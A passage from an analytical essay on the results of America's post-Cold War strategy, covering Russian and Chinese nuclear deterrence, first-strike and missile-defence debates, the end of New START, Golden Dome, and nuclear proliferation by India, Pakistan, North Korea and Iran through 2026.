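Russia recovered only in part. Cheney expected no large conventional challenge from the former Soviet Union for at least the rest of the 1990s, and none came. Russia later rebuilt enough strength to invade its neighbours, and the 2026 strategy describes its "deep reservoirs" of military and industrial power, according to Axios' *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026). But it never regained the Soviet position in Europe or came close to the Soviet Union's global power. This outcome mostly met the first objective of 1992, which concerned a threat on the Soviet scale, but fell much further short of the hope for a democratic and friendly Russia.

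The plan failed to prevent China from becoming a rival. By 2025 the White House described the United States and China as economic "near-peers", and in its January 2026 strategy the Pentagon referred to the speed, scale and quality of China's "historic" military build-up.

The drafters had not prepared for a challenger like China, which grew for decades within its own borders, mostly by trading with the countries that the plan was protecting. They expected a rival to seize a rich region, as Iraq had tried to do, or to rearm suddenly, which would give the Americans several years of warning. In March 1992 Vesser, the retired general who coordinated the drafting, had wanted to keep a definition of a critical region as one whose resources and population could generate global power under consolidated control. China, with about a quarter of the world's people already under one government, came close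 to meeting that definition on its own, and American troops stationed abroad could not prevent its own government from controlling it.

To stop China from becoming a rival, the United States would probably have had to slow China's economic growth as well as deter its armed forces. That would have meant shutting a very poor country out of the open world economy while offering almost every other country access to it as a reason to accept American leadership.

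The plan worked best with Germany and Japan. Many scholars had expected both to turn their wealth into military power, but neither did. Both kept their alliances with the United States and relied on it for much of their security for the next three decades.

But the policy deserves only part of the credit, because Japan and Germany already had strong reasons for restraint before the 1992 draft. Japan's postwar constitution renounced war. In the 1990 treaty that allowed reunification, Germany accepted a limit of 370,000 troops and renewed its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. As Brooks and Wohlforth pointed out, a serious bid for military power would also have alarmed their neighbours. And Japan's economy stagnated after 1991, which would have made a challenge much harder to pay for.

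The American presence still probably helped. European governments wanted the troops to stay, and even Mikhail Gorbachev came to prefer a united Germany tied to Washington over a neutral one. Without American protection, Japan would have had to rely on its own forces against a nuclear-armed North Korea and a much stronger China, and it might not have stayed restrained. So the draft was probably right that reassurance could keep allies from competing, but those allies had little wish to compete in the first place.

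The reversal of 2025 is an imperfect test of whether American protection had kept allied forces small. If it had, allies should now arm more, and they have promised to, but Russia's war in Ukraine and Washington's demands for increases could also explain those promises. Larger armies would not make Germany or Japan rivals of the United States so long as they were arming against Russia and China.

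## Russian and Chinese nuclear forces as a limit on American power

The Pentagon's 1992 plan dealt with rivals that might appear later, but it offered no way to remove Russia's existing ability to destroy the United States within an hour. Russia was weak in most other ways. Its economy in 1999 was less than half the size of the Netherlands' at market exchange rates. But no American government tried to conquer or disarm it, because Russia could have retaliated. China had the same kind of protection, though much weaker, and in the early 2000s it was unclear how far either country could rely on it.

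### How a second-strike force works

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Submarines are usually the hardest to destroy because they can stay under water for months, and an attacker would have to sink every one on patrol at about the same time. Each of Russia's newest missile submarines carries 16 missiles with up to six warheads apiece, according to *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), so one surviving boat could devastate dozens of cities. But a submarine in port is an easy target, and a navy short of money keeps most of its submarines there.

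Mobile missiles serve a similar purpose on land. In a crisis, heavy trucks carry them out of their garrisons to hiding places in forests or tunnels. An attacker has to know where each truck will be when the warheads land, which may be half an hour after launch.

Silos cannot move, so engineers bury them in thick concrete and steel, and a warhead has to land very close to destroy one. An attacker would normally aim at least two warheads at each silo. A country that builds hundreds of silos can therefore use up much of the attacker's arsenal, even if some of the silos are empty.

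Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars then track the warheads. A government that gets this warning in time can fire its own missiles before the attack destroys them. This practice, called launch on warning, means that even missiles in vulnerable silos can be used to retaliate, but a false alarm could start a war. Retaliating after an attack also requires that someone survive to give the order and that the order reach the forces. Russia has three missiles that carry a command module instead of warheads, to transmit launch orders if the attack has cut ordinary communications.

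If the United States had invaded Russia in 1999 and defeated its army, a Russian government about to fall would have had little left to lose by firing its nuclear weapons. Even a few warheads could have killed millions of Americans. No gain from conquering Russia would have been worth that, however easily American forces won on the ground.

The protection has limits, because a threat of nuclear retaliation is believable only when a state's most vital interests are at stake. Russia could not credibly threaten to destroy New York over Serbia, since American retaliation would have destroyed Russia too. NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 despite Russia's objections.

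### A worked example

If an attack has a 0.98 probability of destroying each enemy weapon, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of weapons. The 0.98 figure is an illustration, not an estimate for any real country.

| Weapons attacked | Chance of destroying all | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 67% | 0.4 |
| 200 | under 2% | 4 |

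To have the same 67 percent chance of destroying all 200 weapons, the attacker would need to destroy each one with a probability of about 0.998. It could fail only once in 500 attempts, instead of once in 50. A state can therefore protect itself by adding weapons, even if it cannot make any single weapon harder to destroy.

However, independence is a poor assumption because weapons often survive or are destroyed together. One warning message could save a whole missile force, and sinking a submarine destroys all the warheads aboard. A faulty fuse design could also make hundreds of the attacker's warheads fail at once.

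In an extreme case, the defender has a 2 percent chance of getting warning and launching all its weapons, and otherwise the attack destroys them all. Each weapon still has a 98 percent chance of being destroyed, and the expected number of survivors out of 200 is still four. But the attack now has a 98 percent chance of complete success, whether the defender has 20 weapons or 200.

When all the weapons in a large arsenal depend on the same thing, such as remaining hidden, the arsenal gives less protection than it would if each weapon's survival were independent. The attacker's success may then depend on one or two facts that it has no good way to check. Defenders can reduce their risk by using several different kinds of weapon, since a breakthrough in tracking submarines would not help much against missile trucks hidden in a forest.

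### The first-strike calculation of 2006

The political scientists Lieber and Press (2006) argued in *The End of MAD?* that the United States was on the verge of "nuclear primacy", meaning that it could conceivably destroy all of Russia's or China's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

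Russia had 58 percent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 percent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last years, and the remaining submarines seldom went on patrol. Its mobile missiles mostly stayed in their garrisons, and its warning system had large gaps. China had just 18 missiles that could reach the continental United States, and they stood unfuelled at fixed sites with their warheads in storage. China's position was close to the 20-weapon case above, except that its weapons were easier to find.

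Lieber and Press modelled a surprise attack on Russia in peacetime, when most of its submarines would be in port and its mobile missiles in their garrisons. They calculated what would survive, using the accuracy, explosive power and reliability of American warheads and the hardness of each target. In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, a shorter version of the study for *Foreign Affairs*, they reported that the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held even if American warheads were 20 percent less accurate than assumed, if only 70 percent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder.

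The University of Notre Dame's *Study offers sobering analysis of U.S. nuclear dominance* calls a U.S. strike unlikely but says that the nuclear imbalance would shape international relations for years.

A commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center reported that American and Russian experts had attacked the projection, and itself argued that the projection rested more on simplified numbers than on "the ugliness and vagaries of war". This objection is serious because the three checks on the model's result varied the quality of the weapons and silos but not the assumption of surprise. An American president would be most likely to consider striking during a crisis. If Russia had already put its forces on alert, its submarines would have gone to sea and its trucks would have left their garrisons, and one undetected submarine could have turned an otherwise successful attack into a catastrophe.

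Other critics asked what dispute could justify risking even a small retaliatory strike. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, recounts that commentators in Moscow dismissed the argument as illogical and badly researched, then speculated about why it had appeared.

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press extended their argument, claiming that technology had weakened the two main ways of protecting nuclear weapons, hardening and concealment. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. They estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 percent chance in 2017, mainly because accuracy had improved. They also argued that better satellites, radar and drones were making mobile missiles and submarines easier to find.

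The claim about silos is stronger than the one about trucks and submarines, because a country can change how it hides trucks and submarines but cannot adapt a silo to more accurate missiles. A 2018 letter to the American Physical Society objected that Lieber and Press had not compared improvements in finding weapons with improvements in hiding them. For example, the defender could jam sensors or attack satellites.

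### Why a president could not rely on it

American planners took the possibility of a disarming strike more seriously than the theory of mutually assured destruction suggests. According to a contribution to a roundtable at ISSF, an academic forum on international security, work by Brendan Green and Austin Long, and by Lieber and Press, showed that the United States never fully accepted mutual vulnerability and invested heavily in escaping it.

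But deciding to use the weapons is much harder than buying them. Nobody has fired hundreds of nuclear missiles at another country, so any estimate of success comes from tests of separate parts. The United States has launched a ballistic missile from a submarine and detonated its nuclear warhead only once, in 1962. Although planners can measure a missile's accuracy in tests, they cannot test whether Russian commanders would notice the attack in time, and the worked example shows how much can depend on that.

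A president would also have to weigh the possible success of a first strike against the consequences of failure. Even if an adviser promised a 90 percent chance of destroying every Russian weapon, the president would be accepting a one-in-ten chance of nuclear explosions in American cities to remove a threat that deterrence was already containing.

The studies by Lieber and Press are still the strongest evidence that Russia and China once came close to losing their nuclear deterrents. Around 2005, the United States was probably nearer to being able to disarm Russia than at any time since the early 1960s, and China was even more vulnerable. The United States did not exploit this advantage, and trying to would have been reckless. But Russia and China could hardly base their security on the hope that every future president would distrust estimates that a first strike could succeed.

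### Missile defence and Russia's response

Missile defence adds to the problem because it could intercept the weapons that a first strike misses. In the example where each weapon's survival was independent of the others', about four of 200 weapons survived. A defence that could stop ten missiles would be almost useless against all 200, but it might stop those four. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 therefore limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended areas each, and later to one.

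George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because he wanted missile defences against terrorists and states such as North Korea. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Even so, the day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The United States later installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a full-scale Russian attack.

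Russia has since replaced most of its Soviet-era weapons. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) attributes the programme partly to Russian leaders' long-held belief that American missile defences could eventually undermine their ability to retaliate. It also cites a desire for parity and prestige, and the inferiority of Russia's conventional forces. The old missiles were also wearing out, so the treaty withdrawal was not the only cause.

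Some of Russia's new weapons look designed to get past missile defences. Avangard is a glider that a missile carries up and releases, and it can manoeuvre on the way to its target. Russia has 12. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range. Russia said the missile flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in October 2025, but Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, think it is probably several years from deployment.

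Russia's heavy Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and a failed launch in 2025 badly damaged its test site. In May 2026 Russia announced a successful test, the first known since April 2022.

Russia's less exotic weapons probably matter more for the survival of its nuclear forces. About 200 of its 327 land-based launchers are now mobile, and it has 13 missile submarines. In March 2026 Russia had about 4,400 usable warheads, with about 1,796 on missiles or at bomber bases and the rest in storage. About another 1,020 awaited dismantlement.

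### China's build-up

China's position has changed much more than Russia's. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the "low-200s" of warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at about 620 and counts 475 launchers for missiles that could reach the continental United States, though not all of those launchers have missiles.

Since 2020 China has built 320 silos in three desert fields, and it is adding 30 more in the mountains for older types of missile. The desert silos lie about three kilometres apart, far inland, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. If the United States aimed two warheads at each of the 320, it would need 640, more than a third of the warheads it has deployed, and it would not know which silos were full. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100, but Kristensen and colleagues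 found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images.

China has also put longer-range missiles on its submarines and probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. Its troops practise firing quickly. In a November 2021 exercise, a missile unit learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered the troops to launch on the spot instead of evacuating. The report did not make clear whether the unit had a nuclear role.

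The force still has weaknesses. American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly, and that year analysts saw covers over more than 30 silos, probably for repairs. China also keeps nearly all its warheads in storage. But Kristensen and colleagues argue that even a large nuclear power could not prevent some retaliation, because China has launchers in tunnels scattered across vast mountain areas. Retaliation was not assured when China relied on 18 unfuelled missiles at fixed sites.

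China's reasons for expanding its arsenal are less certain, because its government has barely acknowledged the new silos. In an essay summarised by Semafor, the nuclear expert Tong Zhao says he thinks Chinese leaders believed their apparent weakness was encouraging American assertiveness. In his view, they wanted to weaken American confidence in overall dominance as well as protect their ability to retaliate.

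The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, though its latest assessment reported slower production. American forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, a number China has still not reached.

In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) discussed how the United States should handle a world in which China had joined it and Russia as a leading nuclear power. Seventeen years earlier, they had thought that the United States might soon be able to disarm both Russia and China.

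China still has far fewer warheads than Russia or the United States. The totals below are SIPRI's estimates for 2025, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported them. SIPRI is a Stockholm research institute, and its totals include retired warheads. The deployed figures are for 2026. Those for Russia and China come from Kristensen and his co-authors, and the one for the United States comes from Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

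| Country | Total warheads, 2025 | Deployed warheads, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,459 | about 1,796 |
| United States | 5,177 | about 1,770 |
| China | over 600 | perhaps up to 34 |

But a state does not need parity to have a second-strike force. If only 5 percent of China's 620 warheads survived and reached their targets, about 30 would explode.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. According to CRS's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, a report for Congress, the treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with 800 launchers in total. It also required the two governments to exchange data, which helped each judge what the other could do. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Its last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads.

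Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. The United States rejected the offer, and a State Department official called the treaty a "bad deal". Lewis and Stein (2026) noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the two sides reportedly had a handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. But in late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

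Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and made no commitment to cut their arsenals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has long resisted formal talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

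Russia and the United States, the former treaty partners, could both expand quickly by putting stored warheads on missiles and bombers they already have. Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent. It could arm its bombers within days, but loading the submarines might take months and the land-based missiles several years. So far it has said it intends to stay within the old limits. Balzer (2026) argues in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the Trump administration would be right to load more warheads. This would let the United States target more of China's silos but would do little to help it find submarines.

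### Golden Dome

Trump has also revived the idea of defending the whole country. In January 2025 he ordered a plan for a missile shield, now called Golden Dome, against attacks by major powers as well as smaller ones. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, mostly for interceptors in space.

The CBO's version would need 7,800 of these interceptors but could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Interceptors in low orbit circle the earth constantly, so most are too far from any given launch site to help. The CBO wrote that even with its other layers, the system would not be "an impenetrable shield" or fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

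General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has put its cost at $185 billion over ten years and says the CBO misunderstood the design. In September 2026 he described a narrower aim (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). The first stage, due in 2028, would use existing technology to defend against attacks by small hostile states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on American leaders. A second stage would follow by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the space interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

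Money is a more immediate problem. Congress provided $24.4 billion in 2025, but the Senate majority leader has indicated most of the next instalment is unlikely to pass. At a September hearing, Senator Angus King said nationwide coverage appeared to be "not in the cards" (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the project outright in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*.

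A missile defence that worked only against small attacks would still concern China more than Russia. If it could stop a few North Korean missiles, it might also stop a few Chinese missiles that had survived an American first strike. China's simplest way to guard against that is to build more missiles.

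## Nuclear proliferation by India, Pakistan and North Korea

Russia and China had nuclear weapons long before 1991, but India, Pakistan and North Korea became openly nuclear-armed during the years of American predominance, after the United States had pressed each of them not to. In 1998 India's economy was about a twentieth the size of America's at market exchange rates, Pakistan's was less than a hundredth, and North Korea could not feed its own people.

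A nuclear bomb costs much less than a modern navy, so even a poor country can build one if its government puts the bomb ahead of almost everything else. To stop it, an outside power has to notice in time and be willing to accept the consequences of acting. The United States failed to notice India's preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests. It had plenty of warning about Pakistan and North Korea but was unwilling to accept the consequences of stopping them.

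### India's hidden preparations

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, calling it peaceful, and then did not test again for 24 years. In late 1995 American satellites photographed preparations at Pokhran, India's desert test site. The American ambassador showed Indian officials a picture, Clinton telephoned the prime minister, and India held off. But the picture gave the Indians a good idea of what the satellites were looking for.

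The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party took office in March 1998 after promising in its manifesto to "exercise the option" of nuclear weapons. Its officials gave visiting American diplomats the impression that nothing would happen soon. Meanwhile, engineers at the Pokhran test site worked mostly at night, put heavy equipment back in its usual place by morning and dressed visiting scientists as soldiers. India exploded three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May. The CIA learned of the first tests from the Indian government's announcement. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the inquiry into the failure, concluded that American officials had assumed the new government would think as they did.

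Better intelligence might only have delayed the tests. The new prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had reportedly ordered a test in 1996, during his earlier government, which lasted less than two weeks.

### Pakistan and the sanctions that did not last

Pakistan was widely expected to respond to India's tests with its own, and American satellite images showed it preparing. Clinton telephoned Nawaz Sharif, the prime minister, several times and sent a delegation to Islamabad. He offered aid and a way to resolve a long dispute over F-16 fighters that Pakistan had paid for but never received. In return, Sharif would have had to leave India's tests unanswered, in a country that had lost more than half its population when India helped Bangladesh break away in 1971. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons on 28 and 30 May.

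The United States had missed an earlier chance to stop Pakistan. From 1985, American law made most aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Ronald Reagan and then George H. W. Bush kept certifying this while Pakistan was passing American weapons to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army. Bush refused in October 1990, after the Soviet army had left, and by then Pakistan could probably assemble a bomb. China had helped Pakistan, reportedly by supplying a tested weapon design.

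A 1994 law required Clinton to punish India and Pakistan for their nuclear tests by ending most aid and arms sales and opposing loans from bodies such as the World Bank. The threat of sanctions was most effective before a test. Once both countries had tested, it was too late to deter them, and the sanctions lost American companies business. In July 1998 Congress exempted credits for farm exports, in time for American growers to compete for a Pakistani wheat order. That autumn it let Clinton waive more of the penalties, partly because Pakistan was close to defaulting on its debts and few people wanted a nuclear state to go bankrupt. India got round some of the restrictions by selling $4.2 billion of bonds to Indians living abroad.

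George W. Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the September 11 attacks. His administration already wanted better relations with India. Pakistan benefited because Bush needed its roads, airspace and intelligence for the war in Afghanistan. He still needed them in 2004, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium work, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology abroad. Khan's network had supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea. Pakistan's president pardoned him and did not let the Americans question him directly. That June, Bush named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally.

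India did even better when Bush offered it civilian nuclear technology in July 2005, although it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which all members except five recognised nuclear powers renounce the bomb. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors and kept the other eight available for military use. In September 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had founded in response to India's 1974 test, to exempt India from its rules. American officials wanted a strong India, partly as a counterweight to China, more than they wanted to punish it for its 1998 tests.

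By January 2026 India had about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170, as Kristensen and Korda estimate.

### North Korea from the freeze to the bomb

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In the spring of 1994 it began unloading spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel held enough plutonium for about five bombs. William Perry, the defence secretary, had his staff plan an air strike.

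American aircraft could have destroyed the reactor, but Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korea's heavy artillery. Clinton's commanders told him that a war could kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days, not counting civilians. North Korea had at most one or two bombs' worth of plutonium at the time, so its artillery probably did more to deter an attack than any nuclear weapon.

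Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994 to defuse the crisis, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze the Yongbyon reactor and two larger ones it was building. In return, an American-led consortium would supply fuel oil and build two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003. Congress was slow to pay for the oil, and the builders did not pour the first reactor's foundations until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was buying enrichment equipment from Khan's network, which gave it a second route to a bomb, away from the inspectors at Yongbyon.

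American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. Bush was then preparing to invade Iraq and was reluctant to fight a second war.

The freeze under the Agreed Framework kept the plutonium at Yongbyon out of bombs for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Critics saw North Korea's cheating as proof that the agreement had been a mistake, but the Americans had no better plan ready when it collapsed.

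The United States knew North Korea's first nuclear test was coming, because North Korea announced it on 3 October 2006. Bush warned against the test and China urged restraint, but North Korea went ahead on 9 October. The explosion yielded less than a kiloton, which was probably less than the device was designed to produce. North Korea has tested five more times, most recently in September 2017, with a far more powerful device.

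### China's protection

Economic pressure was the main alternative to war, and it depended on China. China has supplied most of North Korea's oil and in many years accounted for more than 90 percent of its trade. Chinese leaders did not want a nuclear North Korea, but they feared its collapse more, because that could send refugees into China and bring American troops closer to the Chinese border. They voted for United Nations sanctions after the 2006 test, then enforced them only as far as it suited them. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions.

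Chinese leaders now seem even less inclined to press the issue. In December 2026 Kim Jong Un made the first official state visit to China by a North Korean leader since 1982. Feng (2026) points out in *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure* that the summaries of Kim's last three meetings with Xi Jinping all left out denuclearisation. Kim also toured an enrichment plant just before the trip. Tong Zhao, whom Feng quotes, sees a "quiet tug-of-war" in this pattern, because a stronger North Korean arsenal encourages America's allies in Asia to arm themselves. If he is right, even China, the country with the most influence over North Korea, has not been able to persuade it to give up nuclear weapons.

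Trump has had no more success than China. CBS News' *Trump says he expects to meet again with North Korea's Kim* notes that his three earlier summits produced no results. Kim ignored Trump's offer to meet during a trip to Asia in November 2026 and days later called for more nuclear weapons, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). Feng expects Kim to demand acceptance of the arsenal as a condition for meeting, and then an end to UN sanctions.

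Estimates of North Korea's arsenal vary. Kristensen and Korda think the country had probably assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough material for at least 90. Trump put the number at 57 in August, and the South Korean defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, responded with 80 to 120 (Yonhap, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). Ahn later said his figure came from a private research institute (IANS, *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026), so it is weaker evidence of what the South Korean military believes than it first appeared.

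### What a small arsenal protects

If the United States tried to overthrow Kim and destroyed 95 percent of 60 warheads before he could use them, three would be left. About half of all South Koreans live in and around Seoul, which is within range, as are Tokyo and several large American bases. North Korea could therefore make an invasion disastrous without using the missiles it has tested that could probably reach the United States.

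As with Russia's weapons, a threat to fire those three warheads would be believable only if the government's survival were already at stake. A small arsenal is therefore most useful for deterring regime change, which is also what Kim has most reason to fear.

Nuclear weapons give much less protection against smaller attacks. American commandos flew into Pakistan in 2011 and killed Osama bin Laden without asking its government. In May 2025 India bombed Pakistani air and missile bases, including some that Kristensen and Korda say probably have nuclear roles. India and Pakistan both took care to keep that fighting conventional. Neither the American raid nor the Indian bombing threatened the survival of the Pakistani state.

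North Korea survived for decades before it had a bomb, so nuclear weapons are only part of the reason nobody has invaded it. But its artillery cannot reach Japan, and a successful air campaign could gradually destroy the guns. A single warhead that survived the attack could kill more people than the artillery would in weeks.

### Countries that gave up the bomb

American policy did better elsewhere. Five countries gave up weapons or programmes after the Cold War:

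| Country | What it gave up | When it finished |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six bombs | 1991 |
| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 strategic warheads | 1995 |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 strategic warheads | 1996 |
| Belarus | About 80 strategic warheads | 1996 |
| Libya | Centrifuges and a warhead design | 2004 |

The United States deserves much of the credit for persuading the three former Soviet republics to give up their nuclear weapons. It paid to dismantle missiles and silos, and it put heavy pressure on Ukraine, the most reluctant of the three. Ukraine also received fuel for its power stations, and in December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. The promise did not commit them to defend Ukraine, and Russia later broke it. Ukraine would have struggled to keep the weapons anyway, because Moscow controlled the launch codes and Ukraine was nearly bankrupt.

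Washington had less influence on South Africa's decision. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the white government was preparing to give up power. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi wanted an end to sanctions and had made little progress with what he had bought from Khan's network. He began secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003 and announced in December that he would give up his programme. Eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. North Korean officials said at the time that Libya had been tricked into disarming.

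All five governments had their own reasons to agree. American money and pressure worked well on governments that wanted aid or an end to isolation more than the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan had dropped nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure during the Cold War, when they depended on the United States for protection. India and North Korea had no American protection to lose, so Washington had less to threaten them with.

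### Cheney's forecast

Cheney expected far more proliferation than occurred. In a November 1990 speech, which Krauthammer quoted in *The Unipolar Moment*, he predicted that more than two dozen developing countries would have ballistic missiles by 2000. He expected fifteen of them to be able to make their own missiles, and half of those fifteen, or seven or eight countries, to have nuclear capability or be close to it.

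By a generous count, there were four nuclear states outside the five recognised nuclear powers in 2000. India and Pakistan had tested weapons, Israel had long had a bomb that it did not acknowledge, and North Korea was close to having one. Iran and Libya had secret programmes but were years away from a bomb. India, Israel and probably Pakistan could already build one when Cheney spoke.

Krauthammer himself thought it a "certainty" that many more states would soon have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. He named seven countries as present or possible dangers: Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Argentina, Pakistan, Iran and South Africa. Of these, only Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons today. South Africa, which he listed as a future possibility, already had six bombs.

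The forecasts were reasonable given what people knew in 1990. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's secret nuclear programme was much larger than Western intelligence had realised, and they dismantled it. This was prevention by force, but the war had been fought over Kuwait. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and all but North Korea could already build a bomb in 1990 or soon after. So the United States and its partners slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though they could not stop a state that was determined enough.

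### Iran, attacked before it had a bomb

Iran had spent two decades close to the position North Korea was in when it left the NPT, able to make bomb material but with no known weapon. Its government has always denied wanting one. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations usually need 3 to 5 percent and bombs about 90. A 2015 agreement limited Iran to 3.67 percent, but Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of 60 percent uranium by the IAEA's estimate, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

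Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, saying it had to remove the threat from Iran's nuclear programme and missiles. On 22 June American bombers hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, the main nuclear sites, with the stated aim of destroying Iran's ability to enrich uranium. Trump said the attack had "obliterated" them. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared that plant on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began.

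On 28 February 2026, while the United States was still negotiating with Iran, it and Israel began a much larger war against the country. The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. American officials said their aims included keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon, destroying its missiles and changing its government. But Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him and the government survived. Iran fired on American allies around the Persian Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, causing the largest disruption to oil supplies on record. By November the Pentagon put the American military cost at $48.3 billion.

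The war shows that a non-nuclear state can also make an attack very expensive. Iran's hold on the strait worked somewhat like North Korea's artillery, except that it did not deter the attack. Iran could not threaten to kill hundreds of thousands of people in an allied capital within hours, and neither Russia nor China was willing to fight for it. Nobody can know whether Trump would have attacked a nuclear-armed Iran, but killing its head of state would have been much riskier if it had had even a few hidden bombs.

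Other governments may draw the same conclusion. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the institute's director, Karim Haggag, says that some world leaders are now advocating nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. He warns that relying on them could make nuclear war more likely.

Diplomacy has not settled what happens to Iran's uranium. In June 2026 the United States and Iran reached a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute the uranium, while Washington waived sanctions without permanently ending them (AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026)). Vice President JD Vance said Iran had also agreed to inspections. Iran's foreign ministry replied that it had not scheduled any visit to the bombed sites (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s Foreign Ministry Says No Visit Scheduled for UN Inspectors* (2026)).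 The ceasefire collapsed in July, and the two sides did not communicate through mediators again until late September (Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026)).

The IAEA said in a confidential report of 13 November, which Reuters saw, that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Without inspections, nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how far the second war set the programme back. The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access. They also warned that nobody had verified the enriched uranium stockpile, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

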